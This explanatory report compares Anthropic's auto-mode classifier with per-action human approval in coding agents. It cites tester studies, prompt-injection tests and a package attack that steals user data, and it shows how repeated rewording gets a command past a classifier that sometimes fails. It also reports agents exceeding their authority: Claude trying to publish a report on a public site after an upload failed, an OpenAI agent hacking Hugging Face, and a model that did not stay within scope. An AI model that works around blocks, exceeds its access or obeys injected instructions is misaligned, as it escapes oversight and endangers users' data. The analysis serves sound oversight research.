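Anthropic's main argument for auto mode is that people stop reading the prompts. Users approve 97% of them, which alone proves little because most commands are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them, so they don't approve everything.

The company also paid 1,053 professional testers, through a research vendor, to do a coding task. Once in each session, the vendor replaced a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. Anthropic's figures imply the following results.

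| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Auto mode allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode caught 89%. A tester backing up the classifier would have stopped only six more commands, raising the share caught to 89.6%.

The testers weren't risking their own work, so they may have been more careless than usual. Their attention also seemed to fade. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is a good reason to ask people fewer questions, whatever one thinks of the classifier.

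Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The harm was also graded by a language model.

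An agent may also read text that contains an attacker's hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection. Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tried 72 such attacks ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If all 720 attempts on a model were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about one in 240. But repeats of the same attack aren't really independent, and counting only the 72 different attacks raises that limit to about one in 24.

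The programmer Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but he wants more independent confirmation. He describes an attack in which a software package tells the agent to download files with a helper program before running its tests, and the helper steals the user's data. He doesn't see how any version of auto mode could stop that. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, which limits their authority without relying on anyone to judge each command. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

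### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic's February 2026 study used whole Claude Code sessions and a sample of 998,481 individual actions by customers' agents, which the researchers couldn't link into sessions. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the data and the researchers couldn't inspect it by hand.

| Claude Code users | Newer | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which they approve everything automatically | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
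| Turns in which they interrupt Claude | 5% (about 10 sessions) | About 9% |

A turn starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. The longest turn in every thousand lasted less than 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, though that figure has since fallen somewhat.

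Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop checking each action and instead watch for trouble. That is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks, and people who found the agent unreliable may have left before their 750th session. Most interruptions also weren't rescues, since users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and in 17% of cases because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

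Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of these stops, 35% were for a choice between approaches and 11% were to request approval. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures don't show whether Claude asks at the right moments. An agent could ask many sensible questions and still fail to ask before a disastrous deletion.

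People seem to supervise agents less on complex tasks, where the agents have more to decide. Among customers' agents, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

The data come from one company's models, and nearly half the sampled actions were in software engineering, where people can run a program to see whether it works, a test that a lawyer checking a contract doesn't have. Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require a person to approve every action. Anthropic sells the agent and so benefits from this conclusion, but the testers' fading attention also supports it.

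### What carries over from aircraft

Named modes, limits that the agent can't edit, and revocation all carry over well to software agents. The shop's owner can cancel the agent's database account, which works even if the agent ignores her messages. She also has to cancel any tasks the agent has started or scheduled, because a task it scheduled at eleven may still run at three.

Stopping is harder to make safe for software agents than for aircraft. An aircraft on the ground with its rotors still can hurt almost nobody, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database may cause orders to be lost all night. Programmers can group changes into a transaction, so that either all take effect or none do, and let the agent stop only between transactions. A transaction can't take back an email or a payment to another company, so somebody has to work out a safe stopping point for each kind of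 job.

Engineers also can't write a complete table of a software agent's actions. They can test all twelve of the inspection aircraft's transitions, but an agent that can write programs can do almost anything its accounts allow. Its mode can fix who approves an action, but with so many possible actions, auto mode's classifier has to interpret each command, unlike the aircraft's battery monitor. Its makers can only measure how often it fails. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with artificial attacks designed to get past it. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it.

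Unlike an autopilot, an AI agent that reaches a limit may look for a way around it. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, but a classifier blocked the attempt. Claude's aim was harmless, as it was only trying to finish its task.

During testing, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI published a report on long-running agents in July 2026. In September it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to developers in mid-November. The release notes reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* describe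 its coding and reasoning but not whether it stays within scope.

Repeated attempts weaken any check that sometimes fails. Suppose a classifier misses 5% of dangerous commands, and an agent keeps rewording the same one. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 14% after three attempts and 64% after twenty. So it makes sense for Claude Code to count blocked attempts and call in the user. A database account without permission to delete records doesn't have this weakness, because every attempt to delete fails for the same reason.
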